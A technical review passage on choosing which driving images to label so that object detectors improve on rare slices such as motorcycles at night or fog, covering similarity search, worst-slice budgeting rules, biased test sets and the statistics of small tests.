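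Suppose $C$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the method has reached round 100. Daylight has 2,000 labelled images and a measured loss of 0.20, and fog has 50 images and a loss of 0.15. The bonuses are 0.02 and 0.15, so the totals are 0.22 and 0.30, and fog gets the next batch. With 500 foggy images and the same loss, fog's total would be 0.20, so daylight would get the batch. A small slice gets extra labels until there is enough evidence that the model handles it well.

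The weak point of Zang and colleagues' method is that it measures loss on the same images that train the model. This saves labels but, as they point out, tends to understate the true loss. The problem is likely to be worst for rare slices, because a network can memorise 50 foggy images and show almost no loss on them while still failing in new fog. Zang and colleagues use regularisation and altered copies of the images to limit this. A separate comparison set would be a more reliable check, but holding back half of the 50 images would leave 25 for training.

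### Results from traffic cameras

Zang and colleagues tested the rule on vehicle detection with three cameras overlooking an intersection in New York City. They also divided PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, into indoor scenes, wildlife, transport and people. They report AP for the cameras and mAP for the photographs.

| Test | How the next images were chosen | Worst source | Mean over sources |
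|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, 2,500 images | Random source | 57.0% | 66.7% |
| Cameras, 2,500 images | Loss plus bonus | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Photographs, 3,000 images | Random source | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Photographs, 3,000 images | Uncertainty, over the whole pool | 42.2% | 47.2% |
| Photographs, 3,000 images | Loss plus bonus | 44.7% | 53.0% |

On the cameras, the rule matched the performance of choosing sources at random with about 14% fewer images (2,160 instead of 2,500). It improved the mean result as well as the worst camera's.

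The uncertainty method on PASCAL VOC started with 600 labelled images. When Zang and colleagues started it with 1,200 instead, keeping the total at 3,000, it overtook their rule on both measures. Uncertainty is a poor guide while the model is weak, so measured loss may help most at the beginning. A fleet with a large labelled set is past that stage, although its detector may still be weak on a particular slice.

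On CIFAR-10, where each class counted as a source, ordinary entropy sampling did slightly better on the worst class, with 53.0% accuracy against 52.3%. The paper's text describes two other methods as best, but entropy sampling ranks first in its table. Choosing classes at random reached only 36.3%. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so this test provides little evidence about rarity.

Long lists of slices also weaken the theoretical guarantee. For convex losses, the bound on the average gap between the worst-source loss and its lowest achievable value grows with the square root of the number of sources, so going from three cameras to the 600 slices in the earlier example would make the bound about 14 times as large. Grouping slices that tend to fail together would reduce the number of losses to estimate.

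### When more labels hardly help

A rule based on loss can keep assigning labels to a slice that never improves. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own objective, training will focus on a single group if it is much harder than the rest. To counter this, they suggest drawing a fixed share of examples from the whole population. With a share of 30% and a budget of 1,000 labels, 700 would go to the worst group and 300 to examples drawn from the whole population.

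This protects the average better than it protects other rare slices. If motorcycles at night make up 0.1% of the population, those 300 labels would include 0.3 such examples on average. Reserving some labels for each of the next few worst slices would help those slices more, but would slow progress on the worst one.

Another approach, *Slice Tuner* (2020), estimates a learning curve for each slice, showing how the model's loss falls as the slice gains data. It uses these curves to decide how much data to acquire for each slice within a limited budget, aiming for a model that is accurate and fair across slices. It updates the curves and revises the plan as new data arrive.

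The three kinds of rule can disagree completely. In the invented example below, the miss rate for trucks and pedestrians is proportional to $n^{-0.4}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled images in the slice. Fog hides 38% of the distant motorcycles from the camera, so more labels can reduce only the remaining 2 percentage points of their miss rate, which are also proportional to $n^{-0.4}$.

| Slice | Labelled images | Miss rate now | Miss rate after 1,000 more |
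|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks at dawn | 200 | 6% | 2.9% |
| Pedestrians at night | 2,000 | 25% | 21.3% |
| Distant motorcycles in thick fog | 600 | 40% | 39.4% |

Dividing the budget by slice size puts the labels on trucks, and dividing it by loss puts them on motorcycles. Choosing the largest fall in miss rate puts them on pedestrians, who belong to the largest slice. If the goal is to improve worst-slice performance, labelling motorcycles is the right choice, because nothing else lowers their 40% miss rate. But 1,000 labels lower it by only 0.6 points, and adding a radar would probably help more. Engineers who want to prevent as many serious failures as possible would label the pedestrians and use other sensors to deal with the fog.

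Learning curves are hard to estimate for the slices that matter most here. A simple method is to train on part of a slice's data, then on all of it, and compare the results. With 20 labelled images, the miss rate might be 60% after training on ten and 50% after training on all 20. If the test set has 40 objects from the slice, each figure has a standard error of about 8 points, so the measurements may not show whether the curve is falling. *Slice Tuner* reportedly beat its baselines even when its curves were unreliable. Each of its curves also describes only one slice, but an image of a pedestrian at night may improve detection of cyclists at night as well.

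### Turning a budget into images

Rules of this kind assume that engineers can get more images from whichever slice they choose. This is true when a slice is defined by traffic camera, and roughly true when it is defined by weather or time of day and the recordings have reliable metadata. To find motorcycles at night, engineers have to search a mixed pool, and some of the labels will go to images that show something else. If 40% of the search results are correct, labelling 300 of them adds about 120 motorcycle images, so counting all 300 would overstate the slice's growth.

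A rule based on loss can also keep assigning labels to a slice when the search finds few images that belong to it. If only 2% of the results are correct, 1,000 labels add 20 images of motorcycles at night. The loss stays high, so the rule assigns the next 1,000 labels to the same slice. Engineers can catch this by recording what share of the labelled images belong to the slice. When that share is low, better query images or a better embedding will help the slice more than a larger budget.

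## Where similarity misleads selection

Methods that search by similarity assume that images from the same slice have similar embeddings. This assumption is least reliable for the slices developers most want to find, because the embeddings often come from the detector that fails on those slices.

### Searching with the detector's own features

In *TALISMAN*'s test on motorcycles at night, the first labelled set contained ten motorcycles at night and 100 other motorcycles. A detector trained on only ten night examples may embed a motorcycle at night closer to an empty dark road than to another motorcycle at night. The search would then return empty roads, people would label them, and the retrained detector would be hardly better at separating the two. Kothawade and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs a "reasonable feature embedding".

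A poor first search also affects later ones. Suppose the detector starts with 10 examples of motorcycles at night, people label 200 images in the first round, and each correct result shows one more. If 20% of the results are correct, the detector next trains on 50 examples of the slice, compared with 14 if only 2% are correct. The detector with 50 examples probably has better embeddings, so its next search should find more. This may be why *TALISMAN*'s gains grew in later rounds, but by then its labelled set also held more of the slice, which alone could have produced larger gains.

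*SIMILAR* computes gradients from the current model's features and its guessed labels, so it depends on that model in two ways. Kothawade and colleagues criticise an earlier method for using features from a network pretrained on balanced unlabelled data, which they consider unrealistic. Their objection is fair, but the current model's features are also limited because it is trained on imbalanced labelled data.

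Embeddings from a network outside the active-labelling loop, such as CLIP, avoid this circularity, but they help only if that network represents rare driving scenes well.

### Objects that no region proposal covers

Similarity search can miss a rare object if the detector proposes no region for it, because the program then computes no features for that object. *TALISMAN* compares the query objects with region proposals from the detector being trained. Suppose a pool has 100 images of motorcycles at night, and the proposals cover the motorcycle in only 60 of them. *TALISMAN* scores the other 40 on whatever else they show, so they rank among ordinary night streets. Even with a perfect embedding, the search can reliably find only the 60. The detector then retrains on motorcycles it could already partly detect, and may improve little on the other 40.

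Embedding the whole image as well gives every image at least one score that doesn't depend on the proposals. In tests by Embacher and colleagues, searching both the whole image and a detector's raw proposals raised one network's score by more than half. But the whole image is a weak substitute when the motorcycle is small. A fixed grid of patches covers every part of the image, though it may cut the object in two.

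Video offers another way to recover missed objects. A detector may miss a motorcycle at 80 metres and find it two seconds later at 40. Engineers can follow the motorcycle back through the earlier frames and send those for labelling. This would not help if the detector missed the motorcycle at every distance.

### SearchAD, a test of searching for rare things

*SearchAD* (Embacher et al., April 2026) shows how well networks outside the labelling loop find rare things on the road. It has 423,798 frames, including all of BDD100K, and covers 90 rare categories, such as wheelchairs, deer, forklifts, fog and open car doors.

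Earlier collections of unusual driving scenes often used software to pick out promising frames, which can discard frames containing objects the software fails to recognise. For *SearchAD*, people inspected every frame. This took a specialised company eight months and over 7,000 hours, an average of more than a minute per frame. Each image was then reviewed at least twice. The contract required 98% accuracy in every batch, which the researchers checked on a random tenth of the frames. The training and validation images alone have 513,265 bounding boxes.

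The researchers then searched the test images with eight pretrained networks, none of which had trained on *SearchAD*'s labels. Each text query had up to three keywords and four longer descriptions, and each image query had five examples. NARADIO, the variant of RADIO that keeps a separate embedding for each patch, performed best, with a mean average precision of 14.27% for text queries and 8.31% for image queries. Text queries worked better than image queries for seven of the eight networks.

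These averages combine very different scores for individual categories. With text queries, NARADIO scored 59% on traffic cones, 46% on horse-drawn carriages, 6% on wheelchairs and 0.05% on bicycles carried on a car roof. Some categories also have very few test images. Seven of the eight networks scored about 33% on deer statues, which is the score for ranking one of three images first and missing the other two.

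*SearchAD* does not test a search for motorcycles at night, because none of its 90 categories combines an object with a light level. That search could be harder, since the network has to match both the object and the light level.

### Three kinds of wrong result

Embacher and colleagues describe three common errors, each of which would send people the wrong images to label.

In the first, the network returns something related to the search term instead of the thing itself. A search for medical staff returned ambulances. In a search for cows, all eight networks returned at least one traffic sign with a picture of a cow among their top five results. NARADIO's top 50 results for cows contained more animal signs than its top 50 for the signs themselves. Labelling the sign images would give a driving team no examples of real cows.

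In the second case, the network does not capture the detail that defines the category. A search for cars with an open bonnet ranked cars with an open boot and door above those with an open bonnet. The same could happen in a search for motorcycles without riders if the network responds mainly to "motorcycle".

The third error comes from confusing a small part of the image with the whole scene, as when NARADIO misidentified dirty windscreens as fog. With a text query for fog, NARADIO scored 1.58%, while BLIP2, another of the networks, scored 87.33%. Comparing small patches may contribute to this error but cannot fully explain it, because NACLIP, a version of CLIP that also compares patches, scored 86.86%. With example images instead of a text query, NARADIO scored 58.32% and NACLIP scored 2.79%.

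A network's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will find a particular slice. With text queries, each of the eight networks was the best on at least one category. Engineers who already have some labelled images of fog can mix them with other labelled images and check which of several networks ranks the foggy ones highest. This needs no new labels.

### Small objects and low resolution

Background and lighting can dominate an embedding when the object is small. Embacher and colleagues tested BLIP2 on objects grouped into thirds by size. With text queries, it scored 13.51% on the largest third and 1.45% on the smallest.

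Part of the loss comes from resizing the image before the network processes it. BLIP2 shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so an object 28 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel-wide BDD100K image shrinks to about five pixels. At NARADIO's input size of 1,024 pixels, the same object would be about 22 pixels wide.

Results for four of the networks suggest that higher resolution and patch embeddings work best together. The table gives text-query scores over all categories and for road markings alone.

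| Network | Input width | Embeddings | All categories | Road markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 336 | Whole image | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| NACLIP | 336 | Patches | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| RADIO | 1,024 | Whole image | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| NARADIO | 1,024 | Patches | 14.3% | 13.2% |

For road markings, the larger input did not help when a single embedding represented the whole image. Using patches nearly doubled the score at low resolution and quadrupled it at high resolution. The CLIP and RADIO networks were also trained differently, so resolution may not explain all of the difference in their results.

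### Fine-tuning the search network

Engineers can also train the search network on driving images. When Embacher and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP2 on *SearchAD*'s training images and text descriptions, its score rose from 9.14% to 12.06% with text queries and from 7.95% to 11.13% with image queries. They used labels for whole images, not boxes, and did not tune the training settings.

For caravan trailers, 76% of the training images came from one of the eleven sources, but the top 25 results came from six of them, so the network did not simply learn the look of one dataset.

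With image queries, though, BLIP2 gained more from region proposals, which needed no further training, than from fine-tuning. With text queries, NARADIO scored higher than the fine-tuned BLIP2. The fine-tuning also relied on months of annotation across all 90 categories. A driving team that fine-tunes on the correct results of its own searches may have only a few dozen images, and *SearchAD* does not show how much those would help. Those images would also mostly show the forms of the slice that the search already finds. Using rejected results as counterexamples could at least teach the network to distinguish a cow sign from a cow.

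### Why a poor ranking can still beat random choice

A mean average precision of 14% can be useful when the wanted images are rare, because random choice does far worse. As with a detector's boxes, average precision is the sum of the precision at each correct result, divided by the number of relevant images.

In the earlier pool of 100,000 images, 100 show motorcycles at night. Suppose a search gets its first 12 results right and finds six more relevant images spread evenly over the next 88 results, with the other 82 scattered through the rest of the pool. The first 12 contribute 12 to the sum, the next six about 1.7, and the other 82 together about 0.1. The AP is therefore 13.8/100, or about 14%.

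With a labelling budget of 1,000 images, this search yields about 19 images of motorcycles at night, while random choice yields one on average. People would have to label 19,000 randomly chosen images to find 19 on average.

*SearchAD*'s results are consistent with this example. Embacher and colleagues also report R-precision, the share of a category's $K$ relevant images that appear in the top $K$ results. NARADIO's R-precision averaged 17.91% with text queries and 10.61% with image queries.

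In the example, the first 100 labels yield 18 relevant images and the next 900 yield fewer than one. People could check the results in order, stop when relevant images become scarce, and use the rest of the budget for a new query or a different network. A search can also be accurate near the top of the list and still have a low AP, because AP counts every relevant image, including those far down the list. In one check of NARADIO's results for open car boots, 88% of the top 50 were correct, but its AP for that category on the test images was 7.58%.

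Selecting by similarity finds far more motorcycles than random choice does, but the top-ranked images are probably those the network recognises most easily, such as large motorcycles under street lamps. Random choice doesn't have this bias towards easy images.

### Query images that show only one form of the slice

A few examples rarely show every form that a slice can take. Suppose all five query images show motorcycles from behind, with a bright tail light, and the pool contains 60 more images like these and 40 of motorcycles from the side. The search may find all 60 and none of the 40. Because every result is correct, the engineers have no sign that the search missed 40 images. *TALISMAN* keeps the same query set in every round, so more rounds would not necessarily find the missing images.

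The choice of query images affected the results considerably in *SearchAD*. When Embacher and colleagues replaced their hand-picked images with random ones of the same categories, BLIP2's score fell from 7.95% to an average of 5.36% over 20 draws.

A varied query set can cover more than one target. In one test, Kothawade and colleagues searched simultaneously for motorcycles and bicycles at night, and *TALISMAN* selected more of both than the other methods did. But the engineers had to know about both targets beforehand.

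Adding correct results to the query set after each round, as ADD does, can widen the search. But the closest matches repeat what the queries already show. Engineers would probably do better to add correct results that look least like the existing queries or that the current detector misses.

A text query can describe forms for which nobody has an example image, such as "a motorcycle seen from the side on an unlit road", but text search does not always work better than image search. In 29 of *SearchAD*'s 90 categories, the best image search equalled or beat the best text search, and there was no clear pattern to which categories these were. For police motorcycles, the best scores were 59% with images and 45% with text. Engineers cannot easily predict which will work better, so they could run both searches and label the top results from each. Embacher and colleagues leave queries that combine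 text and images to future work.

The wording of a text query can also matter. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts text queries, often failed to recognise the word "rollator" (a wheeled walking frame) and gave a car a higher score. With a longer description, it matched the words "the image" to the badge on the recording car's bonnet. "A person walking with their rollator" worked best. Most of the networks that compare embeddings were much less sensitive to wording and also faster. GroundingDINO took more than 20 hours to search the test set, while BLIP2 took less than six seconds once it had computed the image embeddings.

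### When known and unknown objects overlap

A search for novelty fails in a different way, when the network's features poorly represent the objects it already knows. In ADD, Kothawade and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because known examples then mix with unknown ones.

Suppose a detector has been trained on trucks and bicycles but not motorcycles. A motorcycle in the pool has a similarity of 0.85 to the nearest labelled bicycle, and an unusual truck has a similarity of 0.40 to the nearest labelled truck. If neither resembles anything else in the pool, the FLCG novelty score is 0.15 for the motorcycle and 0.60 for the truck. Annotators therefore label the truck, which belongs to a known class, and the motorcycle stays in the pool.

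ADD limits the waste by adding the truck to the conditioning set, so similar trucks score lower in the next round. This does not help find the motorcycle, whose embedding is still close to a bicycle's. An embedding from another network may separate the two, and a text search for motorcycles may find it if someone thinks to run one.

ADD's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mostly avoided this problem, because 1,000 labelled images of each known class let the classifier learn those classes well. A driving detector trained on only a few examples of unusual trucks is more vulnerable to it.

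### An episode assigned to the wrong slice

STREAMLINE uses similarity to decide which slice a whole batch of images belongs to, so one mistake affects hundreds of labels. In the earlier budget example, a rare episode arrives in the third round and gets 453 labels. Suppose that episode is foggy and the program assigns it to clear weather, which has 1,297 labelled images. The budget falls to

$$125+125\times\frac{200}{1297}\approx 144$$

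The program also compares the foggy images with labelled images of clear streets instead of labelled images of fog. Nearly all of them look new by comparison, so it may choose scenes that closely match fog it has already labelled. It then adds the 144 images to the clear-weather slice. This makes the slice a better match for the next foggy episode, so the program is more likely to misplace that episode too.

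If the program makes the opposite mistake and takes a clear episode for fog, it uses all 203 saved labels on clear images. The fog slice then appears to grow from 200 images to 653, although only 200 show fog. If fog arrives in the next round, it gets only the normal 250 labels.

The method can still help if it sometimes chooses the wrong slice. STREAMLINE did so in some rounds of Beck and colleagues' satellite-image test, yet still performed best on the rare slice. To prevent such mistakes, a person could check ten frames from each episode to confirm the condition before the program uses its labelling budget. That takes a minute or two, much less time than drawing boxes on hundreds of images.

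### Pretrained features in active learning

Finding the right images is useful only if the detector improves when it trains on them. The closest evidence from driving comes from Tsujimoto, who selected data using networks separate from the 3D detector and so avoided the circular dependence. This selection helped with motorcycles and bicycles but not with construction vehicles.

*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) computes embeddings once for the whole dataset, using CLIP and DINOv2 (a network pretrained on photographs without human labels). In each round, it trains only a linear classifier on the fixed DINOv2 features, so any difference between selection rules must come from the images they choose. However, a linear classifier cannot recover a distinction that the features have lost. Engineers who retrain a whole detector have a better chance of doing so.

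Better embeddings may also change which selection rule works best. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) compares uncertainty and variety rules across fixed text embeddings of different quality. According to its subtitle, embedding quality "dictates" whether a rule succeeds. The rules may rank differently for street scenes, since the experiments use text.

A larger network is not always the better choice. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025) tests ways to choose the first medical images to label. The table shows average scores from one set of its results for two selection rules that favour typical images over outliers.

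| Rule | DINOv2 version | Score with 2% labelled | Score with 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbCover | Base | 65 | 69 |
| ProbCover | Giant | 51 | 76 |
| TypiClust | Base | 59 | 60 |
| TypiClust | Giant | 40 | 66 |

With both rules, the giant version did worse at the smaller budget and better at the larger one. The scores vary by 14 to 26 points around these averages, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. Both rules also seek typical images, which is nearly the opposite of searching for a rare slice.

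### Leaving some labels to chance

Choosing part of each batch at random can guard against errors that every embedding shares. This need not cancel the gains from targeting, since the training sets that improved Tsujimoto's detector were half random.

Labelling random images is a good way to reveal common conditions that the search misses. If 5% of the pool shows wet roads and the search returns none of those images, a random sample of 100 will include about five. Random sampling is much worse at finding what remains of a rare slice. In the example with 100 motorcycles at night, the search leaves 81 of them among 99,000 images. Labelling another 1,000 images at random would find 0.8 of them on average, with a 44% chance of finding none. If all 81 are among the pool's 30,000 night images, sampling only from those would raise the average to 2.7 and cut the chance of finding none to about 7%.

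## How to tell whether the worst failures have decreased

After labelling 1,000 more images, a team might claim that its search found more rare cases, that the detector's average precision (AP) on the targeted slice rose, that performance on the worst slice improved, or that the car became safer. Each claim needs its own evidence. In Jiang and colleagues' tests at Waymo, for example, one selection rule found far more large vehicles than random selection did, but it did not raise AP on them.

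| Claim | Evidence needed | Driving studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| The search found more rare cases | A check of the selected images by people | Embacher and colleagues (*SearchAD*) |
| AP on the targeted slice rose | A retrained detector and labelled test images from the slice | Kothawade and colleagues (*TALISMAN*), Beck and colleagues (STREAMLINE) |
| Worst-slice performance improved | Scores on every slice in a fixed list, before and after | Zang and colleagues, for three traffic cameras |
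| The car became safer | Crash or near-crash rates for the whole vehicle | None of these |

AP can rise even when the detector misses as many objects as before. In the earlier example with four motorcycles and five boxes, AP was 69%. If the false alarm in third place swaps ranks with the correct box in fourth, AP rises to 75%, but the detector still misses the same motorcycle. Finding a motorcycle 15 metres away may also raise AP without preventing a crash, because a car travelling at 40 mph cannot stop in that distance. Testers can report miss rates by distance, at the confidence threshold the car uses.

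### What a small test slice can show

Suppose a detector finds all 60 motorcycles in a night-time test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

A detector that finds all 60 motorcycles in a test could still have a miss rate of about one in 20. A single miss among the 60 raises this upper bound to 7.7%. For larger tests without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 encounters, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

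Repeating the test until the detector passes makes a pass much less convincing. A detector that misses 5% of motorcycles has a 4.6% chance of a perfect score on 60 encounters, but a 61% chance of at least one perfect score in 20 such tests. For the same reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) rules out extending a road test of this kind after a failure. Reusing the same 60 motorcycles after every round of training causes a different problem, because the team gradually picks whatever works on those 60.

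Video makes a test look larger than it is. Sixty consecutive frames may show one motorcycle for two seconds, and a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If each encounter lasts $m$ frames and the results within an encounter have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty motorcycles filmed for 30 frames each give 600 frames. With a correlation of 0.8, these are worth about 25 independent frames, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 11%, not 0.5%. Even separate motorcycles may not be independent if the car filmed them on the same street on the same night.

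Engineers comparing two detectors on the same objects should count the objects whose result changed. Suppose retraining reduces the number of missed motorcycles from 30 of 60 to 24. If the new detector finds six that the old one missed and misses none that the old one found, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it finds 12 and loses six, the miss rate falls by the same ten points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time.

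### When another slice becomes the worst

A large improvement on one slice may barely change worst-slice performance, as in this invented example:

| Slice | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles at night | 50% | 20% |
| Pedestrians in fog | 42% | 44% |
| Cyclists in rain | 30% | 29% |

The miss rate for motorcycles fell by 30 points, but the worst miss rate fell by only six, from 50% to 44%, because pedestrians in fog are now the worst slice. More images of motorcycles at night would not lower the worst miss rate further unless they also helped the model detect pedestrians in fog. If retraining had raised the miss rate for pedestrians in fog to 51%, the worst miss rate would have risen despite the improvement on motorcycles.

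Chance can also make a slice look like the worst. Suppose 20 slices all have a true miss rate of 20%, and the test set has 50 objects from each. The highest measured rate will be about 31% on average. If engineers label more images for that slice and test it again on fresh objects, they should expect a miss rate of about 20% even if the new labels did nothing. They can avoid crediting the labels with this drop by using one set of images to identify the worst slice and another to measure its starting miss rate.

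The worst category can be unstable. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports simulated collision rates for two versions of a driving model, Alpamayo, in four kinds of unusual event. One version did worst at complex intersections, where it collided in 71.4% of events. The other did worst in encounters with cyclists, where it collided in 100%, compared with 50% for the first version. Rates such as 33.3%, 50% and 100% suggest that each category contains only a few events. With two collisions in four events, for example, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

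### Why selected images make a biased test set

Images from earlier labelling rounds do not represent the road, because a selection rule chose them, so they make poor test data even though they are already labelled. Suppose 900 night images show a motorcycle under street lamps, where the detector misses 10%, and 100 show one on an unlit road, where it misses 60%. The true miss rate is 15%, but if the rule selects 50 images of each kind, the measured rate is 35%.

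Selecting difficult examples raises the measured error, as it did here, while testing on images from the model's training set lowers it. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) notes that the two biases can partly cancel each other, so a score may look plausible even when both affect it. Similarity search can also make the test too easy if it mainly finds the motorcycles that the network represents well.

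*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) corrects for selection by weighting each result according to how likely its image was to be selected. In the example, each selected street-lamp image stands for 18 images and each unlit one for two. The selected street-lamp images contain 5 misses and the unlit ones contain 30, so the corrected miss rate is (5 × 18 + 30 × 2)/1,000, or 15%.

The correction works only if every image had a known chance of selection above zero. *TALISMAN*'s greedy algorithm always takes the highest-scoring image, so most of the pool had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for this. *Active Testing* (2021) instead draws test images at random with unequal probabilities. Ordinary random sampling is unbiased but noisy when the test set is small, and well-chosen probabilities can reduce the noise. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that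 uncorrected averages were still biased, and that estimating part of its own correction from the selected labels could introduce a small bias.

Weighted estimates are unreliable when the slice is very rare. In the earlier search, the top 1,000 images included 19 motorcycles at night, and the other 99,000 included 81. Suppose testers label all of the top 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the rest, in which they find one motorcycle. That motorcycle counts as 99, because each image in the random sample represents 99 images. If the detector misses two of the 19, the estimated miss rate is 2% (2/118) when it detects the motorcycle in the random sample and 86% (101/118) when it doesn't.

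A stratified test set, with a fixed number of examples from each slice, gives steadier results if the testers fill it without using the search. They can set aside whole drives before any selection begins and look through randomly chosen night frames from them. If 100 of every 30,000 night images show a motorcycle, finding 60 means checking about 18,000 frames, which takes 15 hours at three seconds each. People need to draw boxes only on those 60 images. A separate random test set can measure overall performance and reveal common failures that are not on the list of slices.

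### How the usual experiments differ from a fleet

Researchers often create the rare slice artificially, as Kothawade and colleagues did in *TALISMAN*, and measure how quickly selection makes up the shortage. A detector that only lacked examples may recover quickly when it gets some. But a fleet's remaining failures have persisted through years of labelling, and some may persist because the objects are hard to see.

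Small starting sets make gains look larger. If the miss rate is proportional to $n^{-0.4}$, as in the earlier budget example, adding 200 images cuts the miss rate by 70% for a slice that starts with ten images, but by only 1.6% for one that starts with 5,000. Haussmann and colleagues criticised earlier detection studies for using only 500 to 3,500 images from PASCAL VOC, and noted that one method's gains had become marginal by about 9,000 images on COCO. They also point out that research datasets contain images someone had already judged worth labelling, whereas raw recordings include many noisy and irrelevant frames.

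STREAMLINE's fog and rain tests used the same computer-generated weather as its training images, so only a test on real fog can show whether the improvement carries over. Most of these studies also define the slices in advance, so they cannot show whether a method would find a failure that nobody had named.

Retraining from scratch in each round makes comparisons fairer, because each detector's performance depends less on the order in which it received the images. Companies may instead continue training an existing detector, which saves computation but can make it forget conditions it had learned. An experiment that always retrains from scratch does not measure this forgetting.

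### NVIDIA's test on two million night images

Haussmann and colleagues' own 2020 study avoids the small starting set and the curated pool. In one experiment, they started with 100,000 labelled images and added 200,000 in each of three rounds, choosing those on which six detectors disagreed most. The scores are mAP averaged over object sizes.

| Labelled images | Active selection | Random selection |
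|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| 500,000 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 700,000 | 69.5 | 69.2 |

The lead shrank partly because both methods were using up the same collection of about 850,000 images. When the selection rule could repeat already labelled images in training, the score reached 73.2 with only 402,000 different images, compared with 69.0 for training on all 850,000. (The text gives the annotation as 42% of the amount for random selection, but 402,000 is 57% of 700,000.) Training more often on difficult images that are already labelled may therefore provide some of the benefit of active selection without new labels.

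In the second experiment, the team tried to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. Few of the 850,000 images used to train its detector showed either in the dark. The team used metadata to shortlist two million night images, then scored them with eight detectors. The selection rule took the top 19,000, alternating between the bicycle and person classes, and experts chose another 19,000 by hand. The researchers then split each selection three times, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. The table shows the gain, in points, over the original detector.

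| Test images | Class | Chosen by experts | Chosen by active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | Bicycle | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| From both selections | Person | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| From the experts' selection only | Bicycle | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| From the experts' selection only | Person | +1.28 | +1.35 |

Active selection's lead on bicycles was 4.6 points on the combined test images but only 0.9 points on the experts' images. Its lead on people almost disappeared. The combined images favour active selection because some come from the same selection as its training data, and the experts' images favour the experts for the same reason. A random sample of night driving would have given a fairer comparison.

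The experts also tended to choose runs of consecutive frames. The paper does not state whether the training/test split kept each run together. If it did not, the experts' test images may have included near-copies of their training images. That would have helped the experts' detector, and would make active selection's small lead on bicycles more convincing.

On the team's older test set of 33,000 images, all the new detectors performed about as well as the original. A team that used only it might have concluded that both sets of labels were useless. Haussmann and colleagues infer that this test set does not cover all real-world conditions.

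### A search of 2.2 million images by object

In *Object-Level Targeted Selection via Deep Template Matching*, Kothawade, Roy and colleagues (2022) searched NVIDIA recordings for objects like those a detector had missed. Someone draws a box around the object in a query image, and the program divides the detector's feature map of each image into cells. For each cell inside the box, it finds the most similar cell in the pool image, then averages the similarity scores. Because the program compares every part of the pool image, it doesn't need the detector to have proposed a region around the object.

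Kothawade and colleagues ran 36 motorcycle queries on 465,000 labelled images, 10.28% of which showed a motorcycle. Motorcycles were at least eight times as common in each query's top 3,500 results as in the full set. The researchers then used metadata to narrow 2.2 million unlabelled images to 239,000 night images likely to show a pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle, and inspected the top 100 results for each query. Motorcycles were far more common in these results than the 3.2% expected from random choice, and at least 1.2 times as common as in the results of a whole-image search.

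This share is precision, the fraction of results that are correct, though the paper calls it "recall". Measuring recall would require knowing how many motorcycles were in the whole pool, and nobody had counted them.

In another test, Kothawade and colleagues used 19 difficult queries, such as motorcycles under cloth covers and bicycles mounted on cars, and took 20 results for each. The detector missed the object in 51% of these results, so the search did find real failures. The search worked poorly for traffic cones and stop signs, which the detector had never learned, returning only images from the same scene as the query. They did not retrain a detector on any of the results, so the study shows better searching but not whether AP would improve after retraining.

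### Choosing driving clips by expected benefit

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, select data for a model that plans the car's path directly from sensor input. Their method, MOSAIC, has three steps:

1. Divide the pool into groups, for example by city, and rank the clips in each group by the current model's driving score on them.
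2. Train on small samples from each group and fit a curve, $a(1-e^{-n/\tau})$, to the gain from adding $n$ clips.
3. Repeatedly take the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain.

In the formula, $a$ is the largest gain a group can provide and $\tau$ sets how quickly the gain levels off. With $a$ = 10 and $\tau$ = 500, the first 500 clips add 6.3 points and the next 500 add 2.3. The method selects high-scoring clips first according to the paper's description, but low-scoring clips first according to its account of one experiment. Selecting low-scoring clips first would make more sense in a search for failures. Scoring a clip also requires information about the road and the other vehicles, so a fleet would need at least automatic labels for the whole pool.

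The main test started with 1,000 ten-second clips and added 4,000 from a pool of 31,539. The overall score combines nine measures of how well the planned path follows driving rules, including avoiding collisions that are the car's fault and staying on the drivable surface.

| Selection rule | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.0 | 94.1 | 83.9 |
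| Uncertainty | 73.5 | 94.7 | 85.1 |
| Random | 80.4 | 96.3 | 90.5 |
| Core-set | 83.6 | 97.1 | 92.9 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 | 97.0 | 93.6 |

MOSAIC matched random selection's score while adding only 18% as many clips. Its lead over core-set selection was only 0.6 points, based on two runs, and core-set selection scored slightly higher on avoiding collisions. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection here, although it had worked well for NVIDIA's night-time detector. The two results are compatible because this version used the planner's uncertainty about its path, while NVIDIA's used disagreement among detectors.

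MOSAIC maximises the overall score, which could slow improvement on the slice where the model performs worst. It first took clips from Boston and Singapore, then mainly from Pittsburgh, and left Las Vegas until late because the predicted gain from those clips was smallest. If the model drove worst in Las Vegas, this order would delay any improvement there. The scores are averages over all the test clips and measure compliance in simulation, not crashes on the road.

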